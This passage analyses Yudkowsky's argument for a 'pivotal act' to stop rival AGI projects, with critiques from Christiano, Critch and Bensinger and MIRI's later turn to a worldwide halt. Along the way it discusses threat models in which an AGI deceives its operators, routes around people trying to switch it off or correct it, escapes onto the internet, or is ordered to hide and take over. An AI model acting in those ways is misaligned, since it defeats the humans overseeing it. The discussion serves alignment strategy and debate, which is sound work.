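A careful project that needs longer than its lead will still be working on alignment when its rivals build AGI. Yudkowsky argued for a pivotal act in the same message to Ngo in which he estimated the window.

### The argument step by step

The message merges several claims and omits one. The argument in Ngo and Yudkowsky has eight steps once the missing claim is added.

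1. For a limited time after somebody could scale an AGI to dangerously superhuman levels, only a very few actors have one. (Premise)
2. Those few actors could all decide not to scale it. (Premise)
3. After that time, too many actors have AGI code that would destroy the world if they turned up its intelligence. (Premise)
4. Among so many actors, at least one turns it up. (Premise, left unstated)
5. Humanity therefore survives only if somebody does something in time to prevent this. (Conclusion)
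6. People without AGI can't do anything that would be enough. (Premise)
7. One of the first actors must therefore do it with its AGI. (Conclusion)
8. That actor must therefore align its AGI well enough to do it without killing everybody. (Conclusion)

Yudkowsky apparently thought the unstated premise was obvious, since he calls the destruction of Earth "automatic". He also writes of the first actor "or actors", so the act could come at any time in the window, even after the leader has lost its lead. In the invented timeline, if Alder refused to act, Birch or Cedar could still act until March 2033.

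His only argument for the claim about people without AGI is that, if it were false, they could act now. This is a reason to doubt that anybody could save the world tomorrow, but a weaker reason to doubt that people could do it slowly, or after seeing a dangerous AI for themselves.

Ngo expected people to use the first AIs of roughly human ability to create great wealth and make scientific advances, and to take AGI much more seriously than they did in 2021. Yudkowsky replied that he mostly expected this stage to last less than five years before somebody had an AGI that would destroy the world if turned up. If he is right and the window then lasts two years, the longest he gave, too many actors will have a deadly AGI less than seven years after the first roughly human-level one. Ngo didn't offer a figure of his own, saying his ideas about pivotal acts were not very specific and he was quite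 uncertain about the geopolitics and the timing.

### Melting every GPU

Yudkowsky chose the example of tiny machines that melt every GPU because it is about as powerful as a pivotal act would need to be. He expects any sufficient act to be about as far outside what politicians could openly support as this one.

The example, melting GPUs, is deliberately not the easiest act to align. The machines would face many complications in the open air, and the AGI would have to get a lot of details right. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had a different act in mind that was easier to align but just as politically unacceptable, and he did not name it. He can therefore truthfully reassure anyone outraged by the idea of melting GPUs that he has a different act in mind.

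Destroying the existing chips would only delay AGI. In a later exchange with readers, Yudkowsky said that the machines would also have to prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. AGI development would then stop until somebody chose to let it resume. One reader had suggested launching a nuclear weapon at every chip factory on Earth, which needs no AI. The answer was that this wouldn't count as a pivotal act, because within a generation people would have rebuilt the factories or found methods that worked on old chips.

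The reader was not persuaded. Leaving aside the deaths and the risk of nuclear war, a ten-year delay would be very valuable to somebody who expected AI to kill everyone in six months to two years, because it would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. Ten years would be more than enough if a careful project needs two more years, but not if researchers need a generation.

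Yudkowsky wrote up the term "pivotal act" in 2015, but it spread mainly after MIRI released the 2021 conversations, according to Raemon's *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022). Raemon thought most people had learned the term from context without reading the definition.

Other readers found weaknesses in the GPU example. Ordinary processors can do some of the same work, and chip designers could find out what the machines were looking for and disguise new chips. More seriously, the eight steps depend on an early holder of AGI being willing and free to act. One reader expected the nearest government to seize the AGI as soon as its makers used it this way, and to use it for something else.

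Yudkowsky agreed that he saw no realistic path to carrying out such an act, even if somebody had solved alignment. He didn't expect the owners of any large AI company, or their governments, to knowingly cooperate. He could more easily imagine Hassabis forming a secret team or making an emergency pact with Singapore than anyone aligning the AGI, but he didn't know how to solve the social problem either. The reader doubted that such a small country could keep an AGI from larger ones. The argument therefore describes what somebody would have to do for humanity to survive, but gives no reason to expect that anybody will do it.

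### MIRI's reasoning backwards from success

MIRI (2017) had reached nearly the same conclusion by reasoning backward in its December 2017 fundraising appeal. It started with the outcome it wanted, asked how that outcome was most likely to come about, and asked the same question about each answer until it reached something people could do at the time.

MIRI thought a task-directed AGI could help end the acute risk period by automating a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks. Somebody would first have to build a minimal aligned AGI, with only the capabilities needed for those tasks. That required the lead and the understandable design that MIRI asked for, and the design depended on choosing a suitable approach to AGI early. MIRI directed its own research at this choice of approach.

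MIRI made a weaker claim than Yudkowsky did in 2021. He wrote that humanity can survive only if an early holder of AGI acts. MIRI presented such action as the most plausible route to success, and mentioned in a footnote other routes that it considered less likely but still worth some of the world's effort.

Yudkowsky's argument starts with a window of at most two years, while MIRI's needs only the threat of a catastrophe within a few decades and brings in the lead near the end. If rivals took ten years to catch up, the acute risk period would still have to end, but the project would find it easier to do its part in ending it.

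Reasoning backward from success can mislead anyone who takes the result as advice. As an invented example, suppose that some project attempts a pivotal act in 80 of 100 possible futures, and 8 of those go well. Nobody attempts one in the other 20, and 5 of those go well. Most of the good futures (8 of 13) then include an attempt, even though the chance of a good future is 10 per cent with an attempt and 25 per cent without one. MIRI was not recommending that any company try a pivotal act. It thought no existing project met its conditions, and it acknowledged ignoring a large number of subtleties.

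### What depends on a short window

Some of Yudkowsky's steps would hold even if AGI took decades to spread.

| Claim | What it depends on |
| --- | --- |
| Only a few actors have AGI at first | A window of any length, so long as nobody steals and spreads the code at once |
| Too many actors have it later | Eventual proliferation |
| One of them destroys the world | Eventual proliferation |
| People without AGI can't prevent this | Mostly a short window, since slow measures might work over decades |
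| An early holder must act with its AGI | A window too short for slow measures |
| It must act before it can align a more capable AGI | A window shorter than the extra time alignment takes |

The middle of the argument holds as long as AGI eventually spreads, because somebody has to reduce the danger at some point, however slowly that happens. Suppose that each project with AGI has a 1 per cent chance every year of turning its system up too far. Three projects have a 0.99⁶ chance, or 94 per cent, of getting through two years without any of them doing so. Over fifty years their chance falls to 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22 per cent. Twenty-three projects have only about a 1 per cent chance of getting through twenty years.

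With twenty years instead of two, though, governments might have time to negotiate, and researchers might have time to finish aligning an AGI that they could trust with more than one task. Because the window is short, Yudkowsky thinks an early, limited AGI has to do the job. Somebody who expects AGI to take thirty years to spread can agree that the danger is real and still reject the pivotal act.

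### Whether a project simply has AGI or doesn't

One reader of the 2021 transcript published a list of objections. The first was to the assumption that "has AGI" is a yes-or-no question. The reader thought an intelligence explosion might make this a fair simplification, but was uncertain.

If ability is a matter of degree, nobody can say exactly when the window opens or closes. The pivotal act also becomes harder, because the leader's rivals can nearly match it and may be able to protect their hardware. Released models have been about that close. The two best on Epoch's index in July 2026 were almost level, so it makes little sense to say that one company had an ability the other lacked.

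Yudkowsky told Ngo that an AGI with the ability of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, and that he worried more about one at Einstein's level. One of his tactics for a pivotal act was to limit some setting inside the AGI, such as how much it could attend to at once, then raise the limit slowly and stop as soon as the AGI could solve the problem.

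For him, the yes-or-no question was whether a project has code that becomes deadly when somebody runs it for longer on more GPUs. A project could have a harmless system today and still be one decision away from destroying the world. This answers much of the objection if running the AGI for longer on more GPUs really is enough to make it deadly. If each gain in ability instead requires a long and expensive training run, an actor who gets hold of the code can't do much with it straight away. Many actors could then have AGI before many of them were dangerous.

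### Lowering the risk a little at a time

The same reader pointed out a scenario that Yudkowsky's argument excludes, in which partly aligned AIs might make later unaligned ones slightly less likely. AIs would then be better aligned on average, which would make unaligned ones even less likely, and so on until the danger had mostly gone. The reader did not think this was the most likely outcome.

Paul Christiano made a fuller case in June 2022, in a list of his agreements and disagreements with *AGI Ruin*. He thought aligned AI could shorten the dangerous period by speeding up alignment research and by demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is. It could also take up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow explosively. For instance, if well-behaved AIs already guard most computers and do most of the profitable work, an escaped AI will find fewer machines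 to break into and fewer ways to earn money. None of this has to be decisive by itself. He thought the search for one decisive act led to unrealistic stories about the future and unrealistic ideas of what AI companies should do.

A little arithmetic shows what the two sides would have to disagree about. If N projects each have a small chance q of destroying the world in a given year, the yearly risk is about N × q. Suppose that the number of projects grows by a factor g each year, while better alignment and better defences multiply each project's chance by r. Every year the total risk then changes by a factor of

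g × r

Suppose the risk of disaster starts at 10 per cent a year, and each project's chance of causing it falls by 30 per cent a year. If the number of projects stays the same, humanity has about a 71 per cent chance of surviving for good without a pivotal act. If the number doubles every year, g × r is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, and the risk grows until disaster is almost certain.

Yudkowsky's figures in *AGI Ruin*, which go from one actor to six in two years, imply that the number of actors multiplies by about 2.4 each year. Each actor's chance of causing a disaster would have to fall by roughly three-fifths a year to keep the total risk from rising. Christiano didn't state his case in this form, and he might say that safety would improve that fast, or that early aligned AIs would protect everyone and so reduce the danger from all later projects. But steady improvement is clearly more likely to work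 if AGI spreads slowly.

In 2022, Bensinger defended the idea of a pivotal act against a critic who compared AI with a nuclear power station. The critic expected most AI safety to come from many overlapping protections, like those engineers use to make a power station safe. The critic also thought commercial incentives might help, since aligned systems may work better, but did not claim that this would be enough.

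Bensinger answered that general rules about complex systems can't be used to predict when an exception will occur. He regarded AGI as a new kind of event with its own causes, and saw no natural force that would make it turn out well if nobody intervened. He also suspected that gradual improvement looks easier because people describe it vaguely, while anyone who names a particular act has to face its difficulties.

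The comparison with power stations is less reassuring than the critic may have intended. Engineers improved reactors partly by studying accidents, and an accident at one reactor leaves the others running. Yudkowsky assumes that the first accident with a sufficiently powerful AGI kills everyone. People could learn from smaller accidents if those happened first, which depends on how long AI is dangerous but not yet able to kill everyone.

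### The effect of planning a pivotal act

Andrew Critch, who had warned Yudkowsky that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, agreed with more of the argument than Christiano did. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he summarized a version he had heard from dozens of people. According to this version, AGI could wipe out humanity unless its makers align it extremely carefully, and if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. These people concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

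Critch accepted the argument's premises but argued that a group with AGI doesn't have to stop the others by itself. Before it is able to stop them, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless. These outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

He also worried about the years before the act. A company that plans to sabotage its competitors has to recruit people willing to be hostile to the rest of the world. Other institutions will avoid working with it. As it grows, its staff will begin to suspect new colleagues who see things differently. Once it has a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before its competitors can shut it down or defend themselves. Employees who leave will warn other companies, which will fear for their property and perhaps their safety.

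Critch expected this fear to make everyone race harder and take more risks, which would shorten the lead the plan depends on. If a rival twelve months behind becomes frightened and works 1.5 times as fast, it catches up in eight months, while the leader's alignment work takes as long as before. Critch offered no evidence of how strong the effect would be, and he thought OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had not adopted the idea.

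He thought humanity should develop the means to disable computers in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, by using electromagnetic pulses that burn out electronics without an explosion. But he didn't want the companies building AGI to plan this.

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch described how many institutions could share the work. They would make the internet much more secure and set up a network of pulse emitters to shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but Critch called it a pivotal process if some states and companies designed the emitters and others installed them in their own territory. He admitted that the process would require solving a great many coordination problems, but considered it safer and more practical than having one company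 do everything.

Yudkowsky asked how Critch's system would work, since somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world. He also asked who would control the emitters and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank that such things are scary. A plan can seem less frightening only because nobody has filled in the details. He was right that the system would need a lot of force behind it. Critch's proposal gives that force to a group of states instead of a company, so rival AI companies would still have less reason to fear one another.

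In a LessWrong discussion of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, a commenter named John objected that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without comparing them with those of the alternative. Getting every major government to carry out an effective pivotal act together, John argued, might be far harder. Critch answered that John was judging the act and ignoring the intention, which would cause fear and panic in other institutions long before anybody could act. Settling the disagreement would require estimating how likely governments were to cooperate in time and how likely a secret plan was to stay secret.

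Much of Critch's complaint concerns acts that attack other projects. A reader of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* preferred a plan in which an AGI would make accurate software copies of human brains, then run thousands of copies of the best thinkers at high speed. Rivals might fear a company with that plan less, though they would still have reason to worry about what the copies would do next.

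### If the AGIs do as they are told

Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act concerns AGI that kills everyone when its owner makes it more powerful. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay posted on LessWrong in 2024, argued that the act would be necessary even with a general solution to alignment, because the first aligned AGIs will probably follow their owners' orders. If nobody stops AGI from spreading, more and more people will have one that can improve itself, and sooner or later somebody will order theirs to hide, grow more powerful and take over.

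The essay compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by attacking, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if nobody attacked. An owner who waits may lose everything to one who doesn't. The world has lived with a similar danger from nuclear weapons, but only nine countries have them. The author thought a handful of governments might manage to hold superhuman AIs for a time, but not indefinitely.

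The essay also argued that a pivotal act would be difficult if AI improved fairly slowly. Without tiny machines that melt GPUs, the first AGI would have to break into other projects' computers, sabotage them, and then watch for new projects. This might fail or start a nuclear war. A commenter objected that if the first attacker wins, then attacking first is a pivotal act that works, so it can't be so difficult. The author replied that an act can succeed and still be bloody, so decent people would put it off. Somebody ruthless might not wait, so the worst owner could well be the first to attack.

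This depends on attackers having the advantage and being able to prepare cheaply or in secret. A reader of Critch's essay asked why everybody assumed this, since the owner of a safe AGI could help make vaccines, threaten to shut down any AI that attacked people, and arrange agreements between rivals. But the reader also noted that safety work takes time, so less cautious projects might overtake the safe one before it could protect anybody.

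After discussing the essay with readers, its author expected the first groups with AGI to attempt a pivotal act even if it was risky. The author hoped these groups would jointly declare a worldwide halt to AGI development, share the benefits of their AGIs broadly, and use those AGIs to enforce the halt with as little force as possible. They would have to agree on this while there were still only a few such groups.

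## Why the act had to be the least dangerous one

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Minimality principle*, argued that each small increase in the first AGI's power brings a small increase in danger. He concluded that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that will keep the AGIs after it from destroying the world "six months later".

Yudkowsky considers a plan least dangerous when it needs the least dangerous thinking from the AGI, even if more of its actions look risky. By that measure, an AGI that demolishes a building might be safer than one that writes an irresistible speech, because demolition requires it to understand concrete rather than people.

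He applied the same rule to the AGI's own reasoning. Asking how to reach a goal by any means, from any field, is dangerous because the answer could involve anything. An AGI may sometimes have to do this, but in routine work it should search only one field at a time. It should get permission before a wider search, and the operators should check the results before it continues.

This puts limits on the first AGI's ability from both sides:

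F ≤ c ≤ A(t)

Here c is the AGI's ability, F is the least ability that can stop the other projects, and A(t) is the greatest ability that the project can align after t months of work. A project that follows the minimality principle chooses c = F. If A(t) is still below F when a reckless rival arrives, the project has no safe way to act. The notation isn't Yudkowsky's, and it simplifies by treating ability as a single number, though an AGI could be very good at chemistry and bad at politics.

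MIRI's writers differed slightly on the minimum the first AGI had to be able to do. In *Six Dimensions*, Yudkowsky wrote that an adequate project aims for the AGI that does the "least dangerous cognitive work" needed to stop the next project from destroying the world. MIRI asked for enough ability to end the acute risk period. The argument depends on MIRI's higher minimum, because a leader that stopped only the next project would have to act again when another arrived.

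### Why a weak act would not be enough

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that no act strong enough to stop every other AGI is also modest enough for a weak AI to do safely, though many people have hoped for one. Such an act would have to be easy enough for a harmless AI but too hard for people, who could otherwise do it now.

His reason is that the other projects don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. To overcome them, the leader needs a system that can do things its makers were not close to working out for themselves, so the system can't be made safe just by keeping it weak. He remarked that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop anybody. He thought having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter would be "cool", but not enough.

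He also argued that developers can let a system fail millions of times in training at a cheap, harmless exercise, but not at building nanotechnology. A project could not even make a thousand failed attempts to burn all GPUs, because people would notice. The AGI would therefore have to succeed at something far from anything it had practised, and stay aligned while doing it.

Neither argument proves that no weak act exists. The first holds only if an AI can help solely by outthinking the opposition, but it might also help by doing ordinary work very cheaply. Yudkowsky allowed that some superhuman abilities might be fairly safe. In a discussion with Ngo, he imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. He thought an AI might find a proof by memorizing a great many shallow patterns, without understanding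 mathematics as deeply as people do. If a theorem could save the world, he would want research to turn to this at once, but he didn't know of any theorem that could.

So a critic could refute him by naming one act that works. If many institutions shared the work, as Critch proposed in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, none of them would need an AGI able to do all of it.

### Why the AGI should do no more than it has to

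In step 6 of its 2017 list, MIRI recommended building a minimal aligned AGI because it expected alignment to be very difficult and thought each further capability would make alignment substantially harder.

Soares explained this in his notes on the conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky. A plan that can change the course of history has to keep working when things go wrong, so it must be able to get around obstacles. He compared it to a laser that has to refocus itself in fog to hit a distant target. But people who try to switch an AGI off, or give it a new goal, are also obstacles. The better an AGI is at getting around obstacles in general, the more unnatural it is for it to give way to these people.

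In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Bensinger explained that developers of a "minimal aligned AGI" should give it as few capabilities as they can and over-engineer it for safety. The system should still work, or fail safely, if it turns out to be much smarter than they intended. He was correcting readers who took the phrase to mean a minimally aligned AGI, and thought MIRI wanted developers to do as little alignment work as possible and then use their system immediately.

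The table shows why a project needs both. It gives a project's chance of success, assuming that each capability its AGI needs is equally likely to be aligned, that the chances are independent, and that one failure is enough to make the project fail.

| Chance of aligning each capability | Two capabilities | Five capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 per cent | 49 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 90 per cent | 77 per cent |

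The careful project does better with five capabilities than the careless one does with two, so keeping a system weak can't replace safety work. But the careful project does even better if it needs only two.

A reader asked Bensinger whether a project could simply run its system below a certain level of ability if it had made the system as safe as it could and the one remaining problem would appear only above that level. Bensinger answered that a project that relied heavily on this with its first AGI would probably be in a very bad state. An AGI that never looks for solutions its makers don't want is safer than one that looks for them and fails because it has too little hardware, since somebody could give the second one more hardware.

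Another reader wondered whether the minimal aligned AGI was the task-directed AGI itself or an earlier system that would help build it. The simplest reading of MIRI's list is that they are the same system, with "task-directed" describing the kind of goals it has and "minimal" describing how much it can do.

### Nanosystems or alignment research

In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested having AI speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky objected that this needed an extreme level of alignment, so it would make more sense to do some other act first. He hoped that if humanity survived at all, it would be by using a superintelligence only to engineer nanosystems, tiny machines like those in his example of melting GPUs. He called this lethally dangerous, but less dangerous than having the AI solve alignment, which would require it to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

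An AGI that wanted to escape could use its skill with AI code to build a successor or change itself, and its knowledge of psychology to deceive its operators. An AGI that knew only about molecules could still build something deadly, but it would find it harder to make plans that account for how people would respond.

Ngo objected that research means solving intellectual problems, not achieving things in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output an AI gives has effects in the world, whatever its programmers call it. He thought the danger comes from having a powerful mind think about subjects where dangerous strategies are easy to find. He guessed that the first practical alignment method would be 98 per cent keeping the AI from thinking about such subjects, and 2 per cent getting it to think about one of them without finding a strategy that kills everybody.

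Ngo hoped AI could become very good at research before it became good at pursuing long-term goals. Evolution rewarded people for seeking power, while developers can train an AI on scientific problems. Such an AI might run experiments well for a few days but lose track of what it was doing after a week. Yudkowsky doubted that this limit would hold. As he recalled, the language model Transformer-XL was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (small pieces of text) and could then handle passages of 4,000.

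In their second conversation, Ngo asked whether developers could train an AI to spend 99 per cent of its time on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing nanosystems would be lethal if it spent 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. If the design took the equivalent of 500 years of human thought, 1 per cent would be five years.

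His own choice has the same weakness. He asked himself whether anyone could build an AI that was good only at designing nanosystems and not at manipulating people, and answered "Perhaps, but not by default". An AI trained to drive red cars can drive blue ones too, because the two skills have so much in common. If designing nanosystems were the same kind of problem as predicting the shapes of proteins, people could perhaps do it safely with a successor to DeepMind's protein program, AlphaFold 2. He didn't believe it was, though he counted something like it among the more plausible miracles.

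Ngo suggested two other acts, both political. AI could help monitor every AI project closely enough for the United States and China to work together, or it could produce evidence of the danger that would frighten world leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky thought any monitoring that countries would accept would be too weak once the know-how had spread. He equated sufficiently compelling arguments with superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst thing to try to align.

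| Work for the AGI | Danger, in Yudkowsky's view | Would it stop other projects? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proving theorems that a computer can check | Possibly low | He knew of no way |
| Science using only data that others have collected | More than mathematics, perhaps less than running experiments | He knew of no way |
| Engineering nanosystems | Lethal if it goes wrong | Yes, if the machines are good enough |
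| Alignment research | Greater than for nanosystems | Perhaps, by making a better AGI possible |
| Persuading world leaders | Close to the worst | Perhaps |

The ranking rests mostly on Yudkowsky's judgement of which abilities come together, and he admitted that he might not be able to explain how he knew. It also concerns superhuman work, because he thought the only decisive thing an AI slightly smarter than a person could do was build a fully aligned AI, and nobody could trust it with that unless it was already fully aligned itself. Ngo noted that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default", since it excludes any combination of smaller improvements, but he accepted it for the sake of the conversation.

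### Whether a narrow task is easier to describe

A limited task may be harder to describe than a whole system of values, even though aligning an AGI to it looks easier. One reader of Yudkowsky's work suggested that stating what a person really wants might take less information than explaining how to solve one particular problem. To melt every GPU safely, for instance, an AGI would need to know which devices count, what to do about one inside a running hospital scanner, and when it has finished. An AGI that shared human values could work this out for itself.

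A commenter on Arbital proposed having the AI learn the details that an instruction leaves out. If a user said "paint all the cars pink", the AI would treat this as evidence about which steps the user would approve. Users would reject plans with huge side effects, so the AI would learn to avoid them. The commenter thought Yudkowsky didn't expect an AI to learn such things easily.

Yudkowsky explained why in a reply to Ngo on a similar point. Ngo thought an AI could have obedience as its goal as easily as making paperclips, but Yudkowsky thought paperclips would be much easier. A goal can be simple even if reaching it takes complicated behaviour, because the AI works out the behaviour. Rules about how to behave have to cover every complication in advance, and he thought a rulebook that did so would be too long for anyone to write. He has also argued that human values are hard to convey because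 their limits depend partly on the people who hold them, not only on facts about the outside world.

This only partly answers the objection. A result such as "these chips no longer work" is simpler to state than everything people value. But a task-directed AGI also has to accept correction and stop when its users tell it to, and Yudkowsky thinks this is about as hard to convey as human values. He can reduce the problem by choosing an act with fewer details than melting GPUs, but he wouldn't name that act, so nobody else can check whether it is easier to describe.

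### The same argument with different windows

None of these writers worked out how the argument changes with the length of the window. The comparison below is an inference from their premises. It separates urgency, the claim that a group with early access to AGI must act before the window closes, from minimality, the claim that the group must choose the least demanding act.

Yudkowsky connected the difficulty to the time available. Ngo summarized him as thinking that no training method would keep an AI from spending too much thought on manipulation. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only the methods people would come up with first, in the three months or two years before somebody else destroyed the world.

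Suppose a project aligns capabilities one at a time, each takes four months to align, and the least demanding pivotal act needs five. The project then needs 20 months.

| Window | Capabilities it can align | Must an early holder act with its AGI? | Must it choose the least demanding act? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few days | 0 | Yes | Yes, but even that is out of reach |
| 3 months | 0 | Yes | Yes, and it needs much faster alignment work |
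| 2 years | 6 | Yes | Yes, with 4 months to spare |
| 10 years or more | At least 30 | Not necessarily | No, though it is still safer |

With a window of days, urgency is greatest and the project can do almost nothing about it. It would have to finish its alignment work before anyone had a dangerous AGI to test it on. The AGI would also need more ability to design and carry out the act within days than over a year. Yudkowsky writes in *What I Think, If Not Why*, an early statement of his views, that the core of his argument works equally well if an AI takes two years to become vastly more capable, but those two years are the length of a takeoff, not of a window.

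With a three-month lead, the project has to choose the least demanding act, and even then it may not finish in time. It can finish only if AI does nearly all of the alignment work, much faster than people could.

A two-year lead fits Yudkowsky's conclusion best. The project can finish the least demanding act with four months left, enough to align only one more capability, its sixth. An act that needed seven capabilities would take 28 months, which is too long. If alignment research is that more demanding act, the project has to choose nanosystems even if it would prefer the research.

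With a lead of ten years or more, slow measures might make the act unnecessary. The project could also make Ngo's choice, since people would have time to check the AI's research carefully.

A longer window doesn't make alignment easy. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky treats the time limit and the need to succeed on the first dangerous attempt as separate problems, and thinks that either alone would be a terrible threat by historical standards. Ten extra years would ease the time limit far more than the need to succeed on the first attempt. A project would still be more likely to align an AGI with two capabilities than one with five, so the difficulty of alignment is a reason to limit the AGI's capabilities however long the window is. But a project with plenty of time could accept some extra risk for an AGI that did more good, while a project with two years might run out of time trying to build one.

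The deadline also changes what "minimal" means. One critic of the minimality principle thought a minimal AGI should be one that developers can align and that is as harmless as possible, even if it couldn't stop anybody else from building a dangerous one. The developers could use what they learned from it to build a stronger system later. That is sensible advice for a project with ten years, which could build several systems in turn, but a project with two years might finish only the first before somebody else built a dangerous one.

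## Whether the window could be made longer

A project with ten years to spare might not need a pivotal act, so the argument for one depends on there being no other way to gain that much time. Yudkowsky discussed the main alternatives in 2017 and 2021, and thought they would gain a couple of years at best or could not be achieved. But since 2023, he and MIRI have argued for an international halt to AI development that could last for decades.

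### Secrecy and security

A leading project can make its lead last longer by publishing less and making its work harder to steal. In *Six Dimensions*, Yudkowsky graded projects on both.

| Grade | Research closure | Security against theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token | Staff may decline to publish a discovery, at some personal cost | Strangers can't wander through the building |
| Improving | A closed group inside the project keeps its work secret, with the leaders' approval | Files are encrypted, and your little brother couldn't steal them |
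| Adequate | Everybody agrees with the secrecy and learns only what they need to know | Major governments can't steal the work unnoticed without a special effort |

An adequate project would screen its staff as governments do for security clearances and run its AGI in a guarded room on computers with no outside connection. Yudkowsky also described military-grade security, but he didn't see how a project could seek it without doing more harm than good, since he was unlikely to trust an AGI to an organization able to provide that much force.

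Even adequate security wouldn't stop a government that made a special effort. The security would also have to hold for as long as the AGI was dangerous, and a longer window gives thieves more time.

When two projects merge, the combined project gets the lower of their two grades. A very secretive laboratory that joins a looser one becomes a closed group inside an open organization. A merger could therefore remove the leader's nearest rival and still help the others catch up.

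In the 2021 group chat, Yudkowsky wanted DeepMind to let researchers keep their discoveries within small groups, perhaps reporting only to Hassabis, without losing pay or promotions. He thought asking everyone to act against their own interests was futile, but hoped that some unusually able researchers would take the option if they lost nothing by it. He would have liked to work with, say, five people at Anthropic on a project closed to the rest of the company. Another participant thought this sounded possible somewhere, since five trustworthy people and enough money for computers shouldn't be too hard to find.

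If his shortest figure describes a project that becomes secretive too late and his longest a very secretive one, secrecy could add up to 21 months to the lead. Secrecy can't delay a rival that makes the same discoveries independently, so the gain depends on how much the rival was learning from the leader.

### Agreement among the leading projects

Yudkowsky told the chat he could at least see how to attempt some kinds of cooperation. Somebody could try to persuade more AGI groups to become secretive, or to coordinate if several of them had an AGI. National security officials could try to convince their foreign counterparts that stealing AGI code and running it is as bad as launching a full nuclear attack. He wasn't sure any of this could be done in real life. He asked people to talk to him before trying, because he could easily see such attempts backfiring, and said none of it would save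 anyone without progress on alignment.

An agreement among the leaders can last only until somebody outside it builds an AGI. In the same chat, he forecast that a second group would build AGI about a year after the first, and many others after two years, so an agreement between the first two groups would gain about a year. He thought even a year's delay in the end of the world was worth having, because something unexpected might turn up in that time. He urged anyone who did not want to destroy the world to consider joining forces with the leader, and not to be too picky about partners.

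In 2017 he had imagined a stronger form of cooperation, in which much of the research community believed that good people should join one particular project and that competing with it was unwise. He thought it would be extremely difficult to create such a project with trustworthy leaders who understood alignment. A failed attempt might produce a competitor worse than the existing ones.

### Public fear and a single global project

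When a participant in the chat suggested making the public afraid of AGI research, Yudkowsky asked what the point of a delay of three months or two years would be if everybody died at the end of it. He also worried that the fear would hurt the wrong projects. If somebody made a breakthrough in alignment, the public might be too frightened to let anyone use it. Officials might also use the fear to argue for a government AGI project, which he thought would be harder to improve than DeepMind.

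The participant answered that public opposition had surely slowed genetic engineering of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky didn't dispute the delay. He said the public had rejected good and bad uses alike and had driven the science into other countries, so the case was a poor example of using public fear to achieve a chosen goal. He didn't want to dismiss the strategy entirely, but said nobody had described how it would succeed.

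The single worldwide project that Yudkowsky called unrealistic in 2017 would have ten or more extra years for alignment. It could always choose a more understandable design over a more capable one, as long as something prevented competing projects from arising.

His objection was largely about who would run it. He wanted a project that didn't answer to Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin or the United Nations Security Council, and he saw no way to set one up. He feared that if the wrong people aligned an AGI, they might use it to cause suffering on an enormous scale.

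By 2021 he had written fiction about a world that stopped all progress in its computer industry and built powerful computers only at one hidden base. When a participant suggested that humanity's real difficulty was its failure to agree not to build AGI, he replied that Earth was never going to make such an agreement, and that the problem was technical at any level of cooperation he found remotely plausible.

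### The turn to a worldwide halt

Eighteen months later, in a March 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky asked governments for something much closer to the world in his fiction. He wanted them to stop all large training runs indefinitely and worldwide, with no exceptions for militaries. They should also shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and limit the computing power used for training, lowering the limit as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

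Yudkowsky was responding in 2023 to an open letter that asked laboratories to pause for six months. Researchers had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to that year's systems, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. Thirty years is fifteen times the two years at which he had capped his minimum estimate on Arbital in 2017. If he was right in 2023, no company could plausibly have a long enough lead, whatever it did to protect its secrets.

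The article doesn't strictly contradict his 2021 claim that a handful of major governments unwilling to start nuclear wars could not prevent a second AGI, because in 2023 he was asking governments to accept some risk of such a war. He had changed his mind about whether it was worth asking.

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI made policy its main objective, supported by public communication, and said research would likely be a lower priority. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood the technology far better and could keep it from reckless or malicious users. Where there wasn't enough political will for a halt, MIRI thought governments should build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

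MIRI said it made the change because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hopeful about persuading people. The public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected, particularly after the release of ChatGPT, and Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. MIRI explained that until recently, an international agreement had seemed so obviously difficult to enforce that it had put much more hope in using an aligned AI to stop AGI from spreading. Neither of its reasons for the change was that enforcement now looked easier. MIRI still considered its policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

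Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. Lisa, a staff member, commented in the update that she had more hope for research aimed at government scientists, regulators and decision makers at the labs than for substantial regulation within one to three years.

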